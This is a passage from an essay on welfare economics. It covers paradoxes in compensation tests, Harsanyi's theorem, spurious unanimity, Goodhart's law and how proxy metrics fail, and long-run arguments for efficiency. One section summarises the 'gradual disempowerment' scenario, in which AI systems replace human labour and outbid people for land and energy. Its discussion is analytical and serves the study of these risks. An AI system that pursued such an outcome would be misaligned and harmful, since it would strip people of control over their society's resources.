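|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| State 2 | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |

In the move from state 1 to state 2, Bob gains a cheese and Ann loses a loaf. Bob could then give Ann one of his cheeses. She would have one of each, which she prefers to her original two loaves, and he would have one cheese, as before. If he kept a thin slice of the cheese he gave her, both would be better off than in state 1. The move therefore passes Kaldor's test.

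In the move from state 2 to state 1, Ann gains a loaf and Bob loses a cheese. Ann could then give Bob a loaf. He would have one of each, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would have one loaf, as before. This move therefore also passes Kaldor's test, so a council that followed the test would switch between the two states forever.

Hicks's version rejects both moves. Before the move to state 2, Ann could give Bob a loaf to stay in state 1. He would then have a loaf and a cheese instead of two cheeses, and she would have one loaf, as she would after the move. Likewise, Bob could give Ann a cheese to stay in state 2. *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada 2021) shows that this pattern is general, because a policy passes one test exactly when its reversal fails the other. Whenever Kaldor's test and Hicks's test disagree about a policy, one approves both the policy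 and its reversal, and the other rejects both.

The contradiction arises because Kaldor's test compares the present state as it is with the new state as it could be after redistribution. Each state looks better when it is the one in which Ann and Bob can redistribute goods.

Scitovsky's remedy was a double test, under which a move passes only if it passes Kaldor's test and the reversal does not. It gives no verdict on the bread and cheese. The double test removes contradictions between two options, but it can still produce longer cycles. Glick and Lozada describe a cycle of four policies and cite W. M. Gorman's 1955 work on the problem. Three policies are enough if compensation can't be divided into smaller amounts. In the imaginary case below, each policy allows only one payment, such as handing over a garden. The figures are welfare levels that only rank outcomes for each person separately.

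| | Ann and Bob with no payment | Ann and Bob after the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 2 and 6 | 7 and 3 |
| Policy Q | 4 and 4 | 3 and 7 |
| Policy R | 6 and 2 | 5 and 5 |

Moving from P to Q helps Ann and hurts Bob, but her payment would leave them at 3 and 7, which is better for both than the 2 and 6 they have under P. Moving back to P fails the test, because neither outcome under P is as good for both as the 4 and 4 they have under Q. The double test therefore ranks Q above P. It also ranks R above Q, since 5 and 5 is better for both than 4 and 4, and P above R, since 7 and 3 is better for both than 6 and 2. These rankings form a cycle, so they cannot match any ranking Ann or Bob might reach on reflection, and whoever sets the order of the proposals decides where the council ends up.

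Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter test in 1950, which Feldman describes. It compares all the distributions attainable in one state with all those attainable in the other, and a move passes only if the new state offers more whichever distribution people start from. This avoids the cycles, but it leaves many pairs of policies unranked and doesn't assess whether the distribution people actually get is good.

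Just and colleagues think that reversals rarely matter in practice. They do not occur if the winners actually compensate the losers. Otherwise, according to their analysis, a reversal requires either an inferior good, which people want less of as they get richer, or a change that lets society produce more of some things but less of others. They argue that new technology and public works usually add to what a society can produce, and that officials can usually adjust a project's size instead of choosing between two fixed packages.

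This is reassuring for many road and reservoir projects. But Just and colleagues also say that Coleman's example involves inferior goods, and the example works without them. If each person's welfare is (loaves + ½) × (cheeses + ½), both people want more of both foods as they get richer, and one of each still gives a welfare of 2.25, compared with 1.25 for two of the same food. The example needs only one state with more bread and another with more cheese. Many of the policies people argue about, such as building houses on farmland, involve a similar trade-off between goods.

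Analysts usually value gains and losses in money rather than in goods, which causes a further problem when prices change. Feldman reports Robin Boadway's 1974 result that when a policy changes relative prices, the winners' money gains can exceed the losers' money losses both for the policy and for its reversal, even where Kaldor's test, applied to the goods themselves, approves neither. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson later found that this normally happens in moves between two efficient states if prices change and people switch to whatever has become cheaper. The money sum is consistent if relative prices stay the same, or if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every income. Repainting a bus lane probably comes close enough to meeting the first condition, but the repeal of the Corn Laws, Kaldor's own example, does not, because it was meant to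 make bread cheaper.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin

Adding up welfare has a formal defence that adding up pounds lacks. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gave an argument for the adding.

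His aggregation theorem concerns a planner who must choose between gambles, such as policies with uncertain results. It assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up. The planner ranks gambles in the same way, using a number for social welfare. Finally, if every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. It follows that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities (give or take a constant):

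W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

The example of a planner who breaks the rule by caring only about whoever is worst off shows why. In one outcome Ann has a utility of 1 and Bob 0, and in another the reverse is true. This planner scores both outcomes at 0, and so also scores a coin toss between them at 0. But the toss gives each person an expected utility of ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain ½ each. The planner scores the certain option at ½ and therefore isn't indifferent, which violates the last assumption. Only a weighted sum avoids this kind of conflict for every possible gamble.

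Harsanyi's theorem does not justify using net willingness to pay. For one small change, net willingness to pay is also a weighted sum of changes in utility, with weights proportional to income if welfare is logarithmic in income. But the theorem uses fixed weights, and these change when people gain or lose money.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. An analyst can double all of Bob's utility figures and halve his weight without changing any decision, so, as in Hicks's thermometer example, equal weights mean nothing until someone has put Ann's and Bob's utilities on one scale.

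Critics also question what the theorem adds up. Amartya Sen called it "primarily a representation theorem", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report, and denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves 2017) sets out the objection, shared by John Weymark, that Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices between gambles and nothing in the theorem connects them to well-being. Suppose Bob is indifferent between £40,000 for certain and a coin toss between £10,000 and £160,000. Logarithmic utility fits this choice whether extra money does him less and less good or he just dislikes gambling. In the latter case, the sum reflects his dislike of gambling as well as his welfare.

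In 1967, Peter Diamond attacked the assumption about the planner. Suppose Ann and Bob equally need the only dose of a medicine. Total utility is 1 whoever gets it, so a planner who follows Harsanyi's rules must be indifferent between giving it to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin. Yet the toss seems better because it gives both a chance. If people would still think so on reflection, no weighted sum of expected utilities ranks these options as they do.

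According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome made the puzzle harder by adding another coin toss, which gives the medicine to both people or to neither. Each person still has an even chance and the expected total is still 1, but now the two are certain to end up equal. This toss looks better still, but it is hard to construct a rule that ranks all four options in that order.

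Harsanyi's defenders can describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from losing to the doctor's favourite, and if Bob minds the difference, his utilities should reflect it. This saves the theorem, but a metric then has to record how people got what they have. A table of incomes doesn't record this, and a satisfaction score does so only if the person is thinking about it when answering.

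### Unanimous approval for conflicting reasons

Harsanyi's assumption that people agree on probabilities matters more than it seems to, because without it even a policy that everybody favours may not deserve its support. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life and welcome that. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to change very little. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside funder no reason to build.

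In a small-town version, half the residents want the town to grow and half want it to stay quiet. The figures are imaginary and show what the bridge would be worth to each resident after they pay a share of the cost. Residents value a gamble at its average payoff.

| | If the town grows | If it stays quiet | Their estimate of the chance of growth | Expected value to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who want growth | +£600 | −£200 | 80% | +£440 |
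| Residents who want quiet | −£1,000 | +£200 | 10% | +£80 |

Everyone would pay to have the bridge, so it passes the compensation test and is a Pareto improvement by their current preferences. But residents who want growth gain on average only if the chance of growth is above 25%, and residents who want quiet gain only if it is below about 17%. If the residents saw the same forecasts and settled on a shared estimate, at least one group would stop supporting the bridge. The bridge also produces no total gain, because each pair of residents, one from each group, together loses £400 if the town grows and breaks even if it doesn't.

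Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each rates winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 85% sure of winning. Each therefore expects a utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 and prefers to fight. Fighting is worthwhile only for a man who is more than five times as likely to win as to lose, and that can't be true of both. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4.

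These cases bear on the difference between approval and reflective endorsement. Mongin insists that the people in them may be "ideally reflective individuals" who can give good reasons for what they prefer. Each resident could think about the bridge alone for a month and still favour it. It takes information that others hold, or at least a shared view of the evidence, to upset the agreement, and even that might not be enough. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that people who start from the same probabilities, and who know each other's updated ones, must end up agreeing. People who start from different probabilities may still disagree after seeing the same evidence, and both groups might then keep their approval.

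Sometimes people agree on their aims and on the odds, and pooling what they know still reverses their judgment. Mongin gives an example with an urn (the numbers here are added for illustration). One ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own and put it back. Somebody then offers them a bet. Each wins £10 if they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two), and each loses £10 if they drew exactly one. Suppose both drew white. Each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other did too, so both turn down the bet. If they had compared draws, they would have known they were certain to win.

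Each can work out what the other drew without seeing the ball. Anyone who had drawn black would have put the chance of an even number at 90% and taken the bet, so each knows from the other's refusal that the other drew white. Hearing other people's conclusions can therefore partly replace hearing their evidence, though Mongin suspects that harder cases would need many rounds.

Economists have tried to keep the principle that a policy everyone favours is an improvement, while excluding the spurious cases for formal as well as ethical reasons. Mongin showed that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a planner who follows expected utility can respect every unanimous preference only by copying some individual's beliefs or tastes, if at all. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respect unanimity only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Their planner then uses a weighted average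 of people's beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, the planner puts the chance of growth at 45%, finds that the bridge loses £180 per pair of residents and rejects it.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) sets out a condition requiring that a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's approval. Neither the bridge nor the duel meets it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses and develops another condition, which requires respecting unanimity where people have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake.

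All of these conditions fail in the urn example. The two people have the same taste for money and give the same 10% estimate, so each condition would require a planner to respect their refusal. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this kind of agreement "complementary ignorance" and notes that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the 2004 condition would already know enough to pool their information.

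Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty, where it is less convincing as a reason to discount people's approval. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first result and dislike the second, while sentimentalists feel the opposite. Each group thinks the result it likes outweighs the other, so both favor the bridge. Mongin denies that a planner should simply adopt this shared preference, because the groups' reasons conflict. But neither group is missing information, so both may go on approving of the bridge however long they reflect. Much ordinary political compromise is like this. If reflective endorsement is the standard, a policy can meet it even when people endorse the policy for different reasons.

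Even if the residents pool everything they know and finish reflecting, their final rankings of the town's options may not settle how the town should rank them. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that, with at least three options and at least two people, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions: it ranks A above B whenever everyone does, it ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and it does not let one person's strict preferences always prevail. A metric therefore can't be expected to match "what the residents would endorse" if that means a social ranking built from their rankings alone under Arrow's conditions. The theorem does not rule out welfare sums, which also use comparisons of how much each person gains or loses. It also does not rule out majority rule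 when people's preferences are similar enough in structure, for instance when everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite point on a single scale, such as the number of hours a day that the bus lane operates.

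## Formal results: what happens when a proxy becomes a target

A metric that ranks a council's proposals much as residents would on reflection may stop doing so once officials try to raise it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed a similar problem in British monetary policy. Economists had found a fairly stable relationship between interest rates, national income and the amount of money in the economy, and the Bank hoped to use it to control the growth of money. After a banking reform in 1971, money grew much faster than the relationship predicted. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

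Writing about social programmes in the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (Campbell's law). One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' test results. The contractors taught the answers to some of the questions, so the scores stopped measuring what the children had learned, and the drilling took up time they could have spent learning something else.

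The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a blunter version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong, because a measure can lose much of its accuracy and still be worth targeting.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the one they call regressional, choosing high scores also means choosing favourable errors. If a council funds the ten road schemes with the highest estimated benefits, some will be on the list because an engineer overestimated the traffic. On average, the schemes will deliver less than estimated, even if nobody cheated.

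Extremal failure happens when the metric goes outside the range where anyone has checked it. Suppose that among people who work 20 to 40 hours a week, those who earn more are more satisfied with their lives. A government that maximised earnings might push people to 70 hours, where the relationship could reverse.

In the causal mechanism, a correlation can mislead officials about what their actions will do. Children who attend school regularly may do better in exams partly because a settled home helps with both. If a city fines parents for absences, attendance may rise without homes becoming more settled, so exam results may improve less than the correlation suggested.

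The adversarial mechanism involves other people with aims of their own. French officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. People can game a metric even when nobody intended it as an incentive. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, imagine a school that offers extra help to the students who a statistical model predicts will benefit most. When places are limited, students who are good at looking qualified have an advantage.

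### How much of a high score is real

Regressional failure affects every inexact metric, and its size is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a ministry has many thousands of proposals. Their true values, meaning what people would think them worth on reflection, follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £1 million. The ministry's estimates contain errors with the same distribution, independent of the true values. If G is true value, e is the error and M = G + e is the score, then

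average true value at a given score = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)) = M/2

True values and errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. A proposal that scores £4 million is therefore worth £2 million on average.

The ministry still gains by choosing high-scoring proposals. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that for normal distributions like these, stricter selection pushes the correlation between score and true value among the selected options towards zero, while their average true value keeps rising. They call this case benign. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 across all proposals but only 0.30 among the top 1%, so the metric ranks those top proposals poorly even though they are much better than the average proposal.

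*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as apparently the easiest kind to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". Here that means halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged but can show that a project isn't worth its cost. The ranking can change if some estimates are more reliable than others. A clinic that scores £3 million by a method with a fifth of the error variance is worth £2.5 million on average, while the proposal that scores £4 million is worth £2 million.

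Two metrics with the same error variance can still lead to very different results when used to select proposals. Suppose instead that 999 estimates in 1,000 are exact and the other is about £32 million too high. The error variance and the overall correlation are almost the same as before. The table gives the average true value of the selected proposals, in millions of pounds.

| Proposals selected | Chosen by true value | Chosen by score, normal errors | Chosen by score, rare blunders |
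|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.38 | 0 |

When large scoring errors are rare, the metric is nearly perfect for a ministry that funds one proposal in ten, but no better than a lottery for one that funds one in 1,000, because every proposal at the top got its score through such an error.

The blunders are a crude stand-in for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses heavy-tailed errors when true value has a fixed maximum. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options first rises and then falls back to what a random choice would give. If true value has a heavier tail than the error, however, high scores become more trustworthy at the extreme.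 This could happen when a few policies, such as vaccination campaigns, do far more good than the rest.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that with a correlation of 0.9 a chooser should select no fewer than roughly the top half, and that safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too cautious to apply everywhere. At the table's correlation of 0.71 it would permit no selection at all, yet taking the top 1% works well with either kind of error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* more simply advises holding back when errors are heavy-tailed and otherwise optimising freely. But a ministry may not know which kind of error it has, because extreme errors rarely appear in ordinary data.

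All these calculations except Majka and El-Mhamdi's assume that errors are independent of true value. Welfare metrics probably violate this assumption, because an unmeasured harm both lowers a policy's true value and makes the metric overrate it. Suppose the error variance is four times the variance of true value, and the correlation between error and true value is −0.75. A proposal that scores £4 million is then worth minus £1 million on average, even with normal distributions.

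### Rewarding the part that can be measured

In the results so far, nobody changes their behaviour to raise a score. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who does, and who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week for her salary and cares only about her total hours. She can drill pupils for tests or develop their curiosity, but the school can measure only the test scores. On a fixed salary she has no reason to prefer either task, so she splits her time evenly, as the head teacher asks. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, every hour she moves to drilling raises her pay without lengthening her week, so even a small bonus leads her to spend all 40 hours drilling. A larger bonus might persuade her to work 50 hours, but she would spend them all on drilling.

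If pupils need both drilling and teaching that encourages curiosity, a bonus that rewards only drilling can do more harm than good. Suppose the value of a teacher's work is the hours she spends on drilling multiplied by the hours she spends on curiosity. With 20 hours on each, the value is 400. If the bonus leads her to spend all 40 hours on drilling, the value falls to zero. Holmström and Milgrom proved that in a case like this the best contract contains no bonus, even if the measured task can be measured perfectly.

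The result is this extreme because the teacher doesn't mind which task she does. A teacher who cared about her pupils' curiosity would give up fewer hours of teaching it, and if drilling made curiosity easier to teach, the bonus might help with both. Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A transport official whose promotion depends on net benefit is in much the same position as the teacher, since drivers' time savings are easier to document than the reliability of Carol's bus.

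### What happens to the goods a metric omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad things can get when an agent pursues a metric that covers only some of what people value. They wrote about AI systems, but the mathematics also applies to a government. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L goods. Welfare rises with every good, but resources are limited, so having more of one eventually requires having less of another. Each good has a minimum level. The metric rises with some of the goods and doesn't depend on the others.

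If the agent settles on a final state, every good the metric omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could still raise the metric by slightly reducing an omitted good and using the freed resources to produce more of a measured one.

This need not be harmful at first. Suppose people value income x and free time y, welfare is x + y, and the limit is x² + y² ≤ 100. They start with an income of 2.8 and free time of 9.6, so welfare is 12.4. A government that pursues income alone raises welfare to 14 when income reaches 6 and free time falls to 8. Welfare is back to 12.4 when income reaches 9.6 and free time falls to 2.8. At the end, income is 10, free time is zero and welfare is 10, lower than at the start.

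In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimizing any incomplete metric drives welfare below any chosen level, given a low enough floor on an omitted good, if and only if the feasible states that reach a given level of welfare always form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people. The condition is met, for example, when benefits and costs add up across goods and the benefit of each good, relative to its cost, shrinks towards zero as people get more of it.

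Real economies meet some of these conditions. Every welfare metric in use omits something people value, and each additional unit of most goods brings less benefit. Some omitted goods can also fall very low, as when a fishery collapses. But the model keeps the resource limit fixed, whereas new technology can raise incomes and make air cleaner at the same time. Governments also don't maximize a single number, because ministers can lose elections and laws protect some goods.

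The model also assumes that providing more of one good can only reduce the others. In practice, health and education help people produce more, so a government that cared only about output would still have some reason to vaccinate workers and teach them to read.

### Growth that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that growth has served people partly because firms and governments depended on them. Firms needed workers and customers. In the United States, labour received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and a skilled workforce, which gave even autocrats some reason to keep their people educated and reasonably content.

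If AI systems replaced most human labour, this reason would weaken. GDP could grow quickly while most economic activity went into computing projects of no use to people. In a milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say over how society uses its resources. In a more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues also expect votes and boycotts to lose force as companies use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

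If they are right, the past correlation between GDP and lives that people would endorse is weak evidence about the future, because it comes from economies that needed people. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe both GDP per capita and reported life satisfaction as imperfect proxies for human flourishing. Reported life satisfaction cannot rise without people, since only people answer the survey. But Kulveit and colleagues think mood-altering drugs and entertainment in virtual worlds could become abundant, and these might raise reported satisfaction without giving people lives they would approve of on reflection.

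Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since their governments depend less on citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs and services. But citizens of both countries have little say in government, which resembles the milder version of the scenario.

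*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people will still own capital and can tax whatever AI systems earn, and that the likelier danger is a few people ending up with most of the power. A commenter, apparently Kulveit, answers that property and taxation depend on the state, and that people may not control income collected in their name. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that kings lost their powers through bloodshed and threats of it, so they are a poor example of a gradual loss. Who is right may not matter much for GDP, because an economy run for a few rich owners could also grow in ways that most people would reject.

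Others doubt that human labour will lose its value. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* discusses "human-intrinsic" goods, which people want partly because a human provides them, and which may include live music. Economists also point to comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade by doing what they are relatively good at, even if machines are better at everything. But having work does not guarantee a living. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, much depends on whether wages fall faster than the prices of the things people want.

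In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out organised opposition. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may strike or vote for restrictions while they still have leverage. That possibility makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would succeed.

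### Keeping most of the benefit

Even a flawed metric can be much better than none. A ministry that funded proposals at random would gain nothing on average, but one that funded the top 10% by score would gain £1.24 million per proposal if the errors in the scores were normally distributed. Moderate selection also avoids most of the damage from rare blunders. In the example of income and free time, stopping at an income of 6 secures nearly all the possible gain. It is hard to know when to stop, because income keeps rising after welfare has started to fall.

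Constraints can help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent must keep every omitted good at its current level, and the metric gives the measured goods the same value people do, any rise in the metric is a rise in welfare. This constraint can be too strict. Keeping free time at 9.6 would prevent the losses but also all the gains, because the economy is already at its resource limit. A minimum of 6 would let income rise to 8 and give a total of 14, close to the maximum of 14.1. But to set that minimum, somebody has to know that free time needs protecting and roughly how much of it people would want to keep.

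Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several metrics. If four metrics have independent errors of the size used above, true value accounts for 80% of a high average score instead of half. The improvement is smaller if the metrics share a fault. For example, wages, household spending and GDP all omit most unpaid care.

Officials can also revise the metric as they learn. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to contracts that the parties deliberately leave incomplete, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a version in which the metric covers the goods that currently add most to welfare for the resources they use, and people update it before those priorities have changed much. They prove that each round improves welfare if the steps are small and the agent wastes nothing. Combining revision with constraints can reach the best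 attainable state.

To revise a metric in this way, people have to notice what they are losing and judge how much it matters, and they cannot learn either from the old metric. Whoever pursues the metric must also allow the revision, but agencies and firms that have done well under the old metric may try to keep it.

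## Arguments that people would accept efficiency as a general rule

Carol loses when the council repaints the bus lane, but she might gain from the next flood drain and from a clinic after that. If a rule of always choosing the efficient option would leave her better off over her life, she has a reason to accept it, including the decisions that hurt her. This is the strongest case for making efficiency a target, because its defenders admit that some people lose from individual decisions. It has three main versions. Hicks expected gains and losses to even out. Richard Posner, a judge and leading figure in the economic analysis of law, argued that people consent in advance to rules that make society wealthier. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that legal rules should aim at efficiency while taxes take care of distribution.

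### Gains and losses over many decisions

In 1941 Hicks imagined a community that makes every change that passes the compensation test and no others. He thought it very likely that almost all its members would eventually be better off. Later versions often drop the "almost". DeMartino, in *Harming Irreparably*, calls this stronger claim the Paretian guarantee, because it treats a long series of uncompensated decisions as one large Pareto improvement.

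Suppose each decision is equally likely to leave a resident £300 better off or £200 worse off, and the outcomes are independent. She gains £50 per decision on average. After one decision, she has a 50% chance of being worse off than at the start. After ten, the chance is 17%, and after 100 it is about 2%.

DeMartino quotes the conditions that the economist Mitchell Polinsky set out in 1972. Gains and losses must fall more or less at random, and no loss or run of losses may be large enough to "bankrupt" a person and end her part in the game.

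If Carol gains from only 30% of decisions, the first condition fails and she loses an average of £50 per decision. After 100 decisions, she has a 98% chance of being worse off. A longer series makes her loss more certain and widens the gap between her and someone who gains from 70% of decisions. Poor residents have reason to expect to be in Carol's position, because adding up willingness to pay gives less weight to their welfare. Glick and Lozada add that some definitions of efficiency favour people with political influence or the money to bring lawsuits quickly.

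DeMartino argues that something like this happened in the United States. Investors and high earners gained from repeated trade liberalisation, while displaced workers generally did not find jobs that paid as well in their new industries. Investors and high earners also gained the most from financial liberalisation and tax changes. This is some evidence that the same people kept losing, but part of it concerns rising inequality, which is compatible with gains for everyone. The long-run argument can also hold despite a moderate bias. In the example above, a resident who gains from 40% of decisions breaks even.

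The condition about the size of losses is harder to meet. Losing a job can damage a person's health, confidence and family life, and cheaper goods may not make up for that. A dam can break up a village. DeMartino doubts that money can make up for every loss, and asks whether one father in a million would be indifferent between his child and a payment for the child's death. Offers of money sometimes reduce local support for a harmful project, while offers of public goods such as a park can raise it. DeMartino suggests that residents may see the public goods as recognition of their sacrifice.

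Even modest losses that fall on everyone in turn can do harm if they come at bad times. Chapman, in *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency*, argues that the systematic pursuit of wealth can leave everybody worse off. In one imaginary case, three residents take turns having a lean year, when they earn £10,000 and the other two earn £50,000 each. Each year the council adopts a policy that costs the resident in the lean year £3,000 and gives the others £2,000 each. Over three years, every resident gains £1,000. But if welfare is the logarithm of income, each loses 0.36 units of welfare in the lean year and gains only 0.08 across the two good years. Residents who could save or borrow would avoid much of this loss, but people with low incomes often can't do either.

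Defenders of the long-run argument can appeal to history. DeMartino quotes the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who compares a society that stays at $3 a day because it forbids every innovation that hurts anyone with one that allows innovation and reaches $137 a day. Nearly everyone would choose the second. But McCloskey grants that the second society might have a safety net like Norway's, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer efficiency without compensation to efficiency with it.

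### Who would lose over a lifetime

Hanson used the long-run argument in a 2009 debate with Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist. Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that "everyone" has to include people with very unusual preferences who already have what they want. His examples were Kim Jong-Il, then the dictator of North Korea, whose way of life no payment could replace, and an elderly, childless misanthrope, who would probably die before the long run arrived. Caplan guessed that at least 10% of people would lose if governments always followed efficiency.

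Hanson replied in the comments by asking whether Kim, at fifteen, could have been confident that no compensation would ever make the rule acceptable to him. For people in general, Hanson thought it was better to ask how many could reasonably expect to lose if they had to decide at about age ten. He put the share at under 1%, "if we compensated for a few simple and obvious factors".

Neither economist offered data. Both guesses could be right, because Caplan was counting people who would end up losing, while Hanson was counting people who could expect to lose beforehand. In the example with even chances, every resident expects to gain, but 17% are worse off after ten decisions.

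Hanson's proviso about compensation is important because a ten-year-old in a poor family may already have reason to expect that the rule will give her wants less weight. If family income is one of the "obvious factors", Hanson's rule includes payments that the compensation test does not require. If people choose a rule before they have the preferences they will later live with, almost everybody can expect to benefit, but one commenter thought this mainly exposed a weakness in that way of testing rules.

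In *Efficient Isn't Moral*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes efficiency as a tool for finding deals that tend to get everyone more of what they want, not as a theory of right and wrong. If many of the people involved don't want to be moral, the deals predictably won't be either. He also accepts that a deal must be one people will agree to. If he knew only that an option would help 90% of people and hurt 10%, he would favour it, but as an adviser he would "sadly" set it aside if the deal needed more than 90% agreement.

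This modest claim is easier to defend than the Paretian guarantee, but it gives a council less support for imposing an efficient decision on residents who have not agreed to any deal.

### Consent in advance

Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, tried to show that people have in effect agreed to many of the losses for which they are not compensated. He compared these losses to losing an honest lottery, where a person who bought a ticket has no complaint. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better rival knew the risk when she opened, and the profits she expected made the risk worth taking.

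Most people who lose from a legal rule never explicitly accepted the risk of losing, so Posner relied on implied consent. Suppose everyone drives and faces the same risk of an accident. Under strict liability, drivers pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they were careless. If all their insurance together costs each driver £600 a year under strict liability and £500 under negligence, every driver would choose negligence before knowing who will be hurt. Posner concluded that a driver who is later injured by a careful driver and receives no damages has in effect consented to the rule.

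The legal philosopher Coleman objected that a lottery player consents to the risk of losing, not to the loss itself. He also thought Posner had confused consent with compensation. A thief who leaves £50 for a £40 lamp has compensated the owner, but she never agreed to sell.

Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, replied that Posner had treated self-interest as if it were consent. A rule may have been in a driver's interest before an accident, giving her a reason to agree to it, but she did not agree. In an earlier essay on Rawls, Dworkin imagined someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. The fact that the owner would have accepted $100 on Monday does not make it fair to force a sale at that price on Wednesday.

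If the question is what people would endorse on reflection, Posner's argument doesn't require that anyone actually agreed, because reflective endorsement is hypothetical too. A better objection is that people might agree only because they lack information, as the painting's owner would have. Reflective endorsement has to survive knowledge of the relevant facts, including the fact that one has lost. The injured driver might still think the rule fair after her injury, because she saved £100 a year and faced the same risk as everyone else. Carol has less reason to keep her approval, since she never had Amira's chances of gaining.

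The book chapter *Consent* calls Posner's concept of consent attenuated and compares his scheme to an auction in which resources go to the highest bidder. The comparison fits cases where people start with very different amounts of money, but it fits the driving example poorly because everybody in that example faces the same costs and risks.

Even people who knew nothing about their own position in society might not choose to maximise wealth. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) describes two well-known arguments about what they would choose. Harsanyi argued that people who thought themselves equally likely to occupy any position would maximise total utility. Rawls also assumed that people choose without knowing their positions, but he concluded that they would give priority to the worst off.

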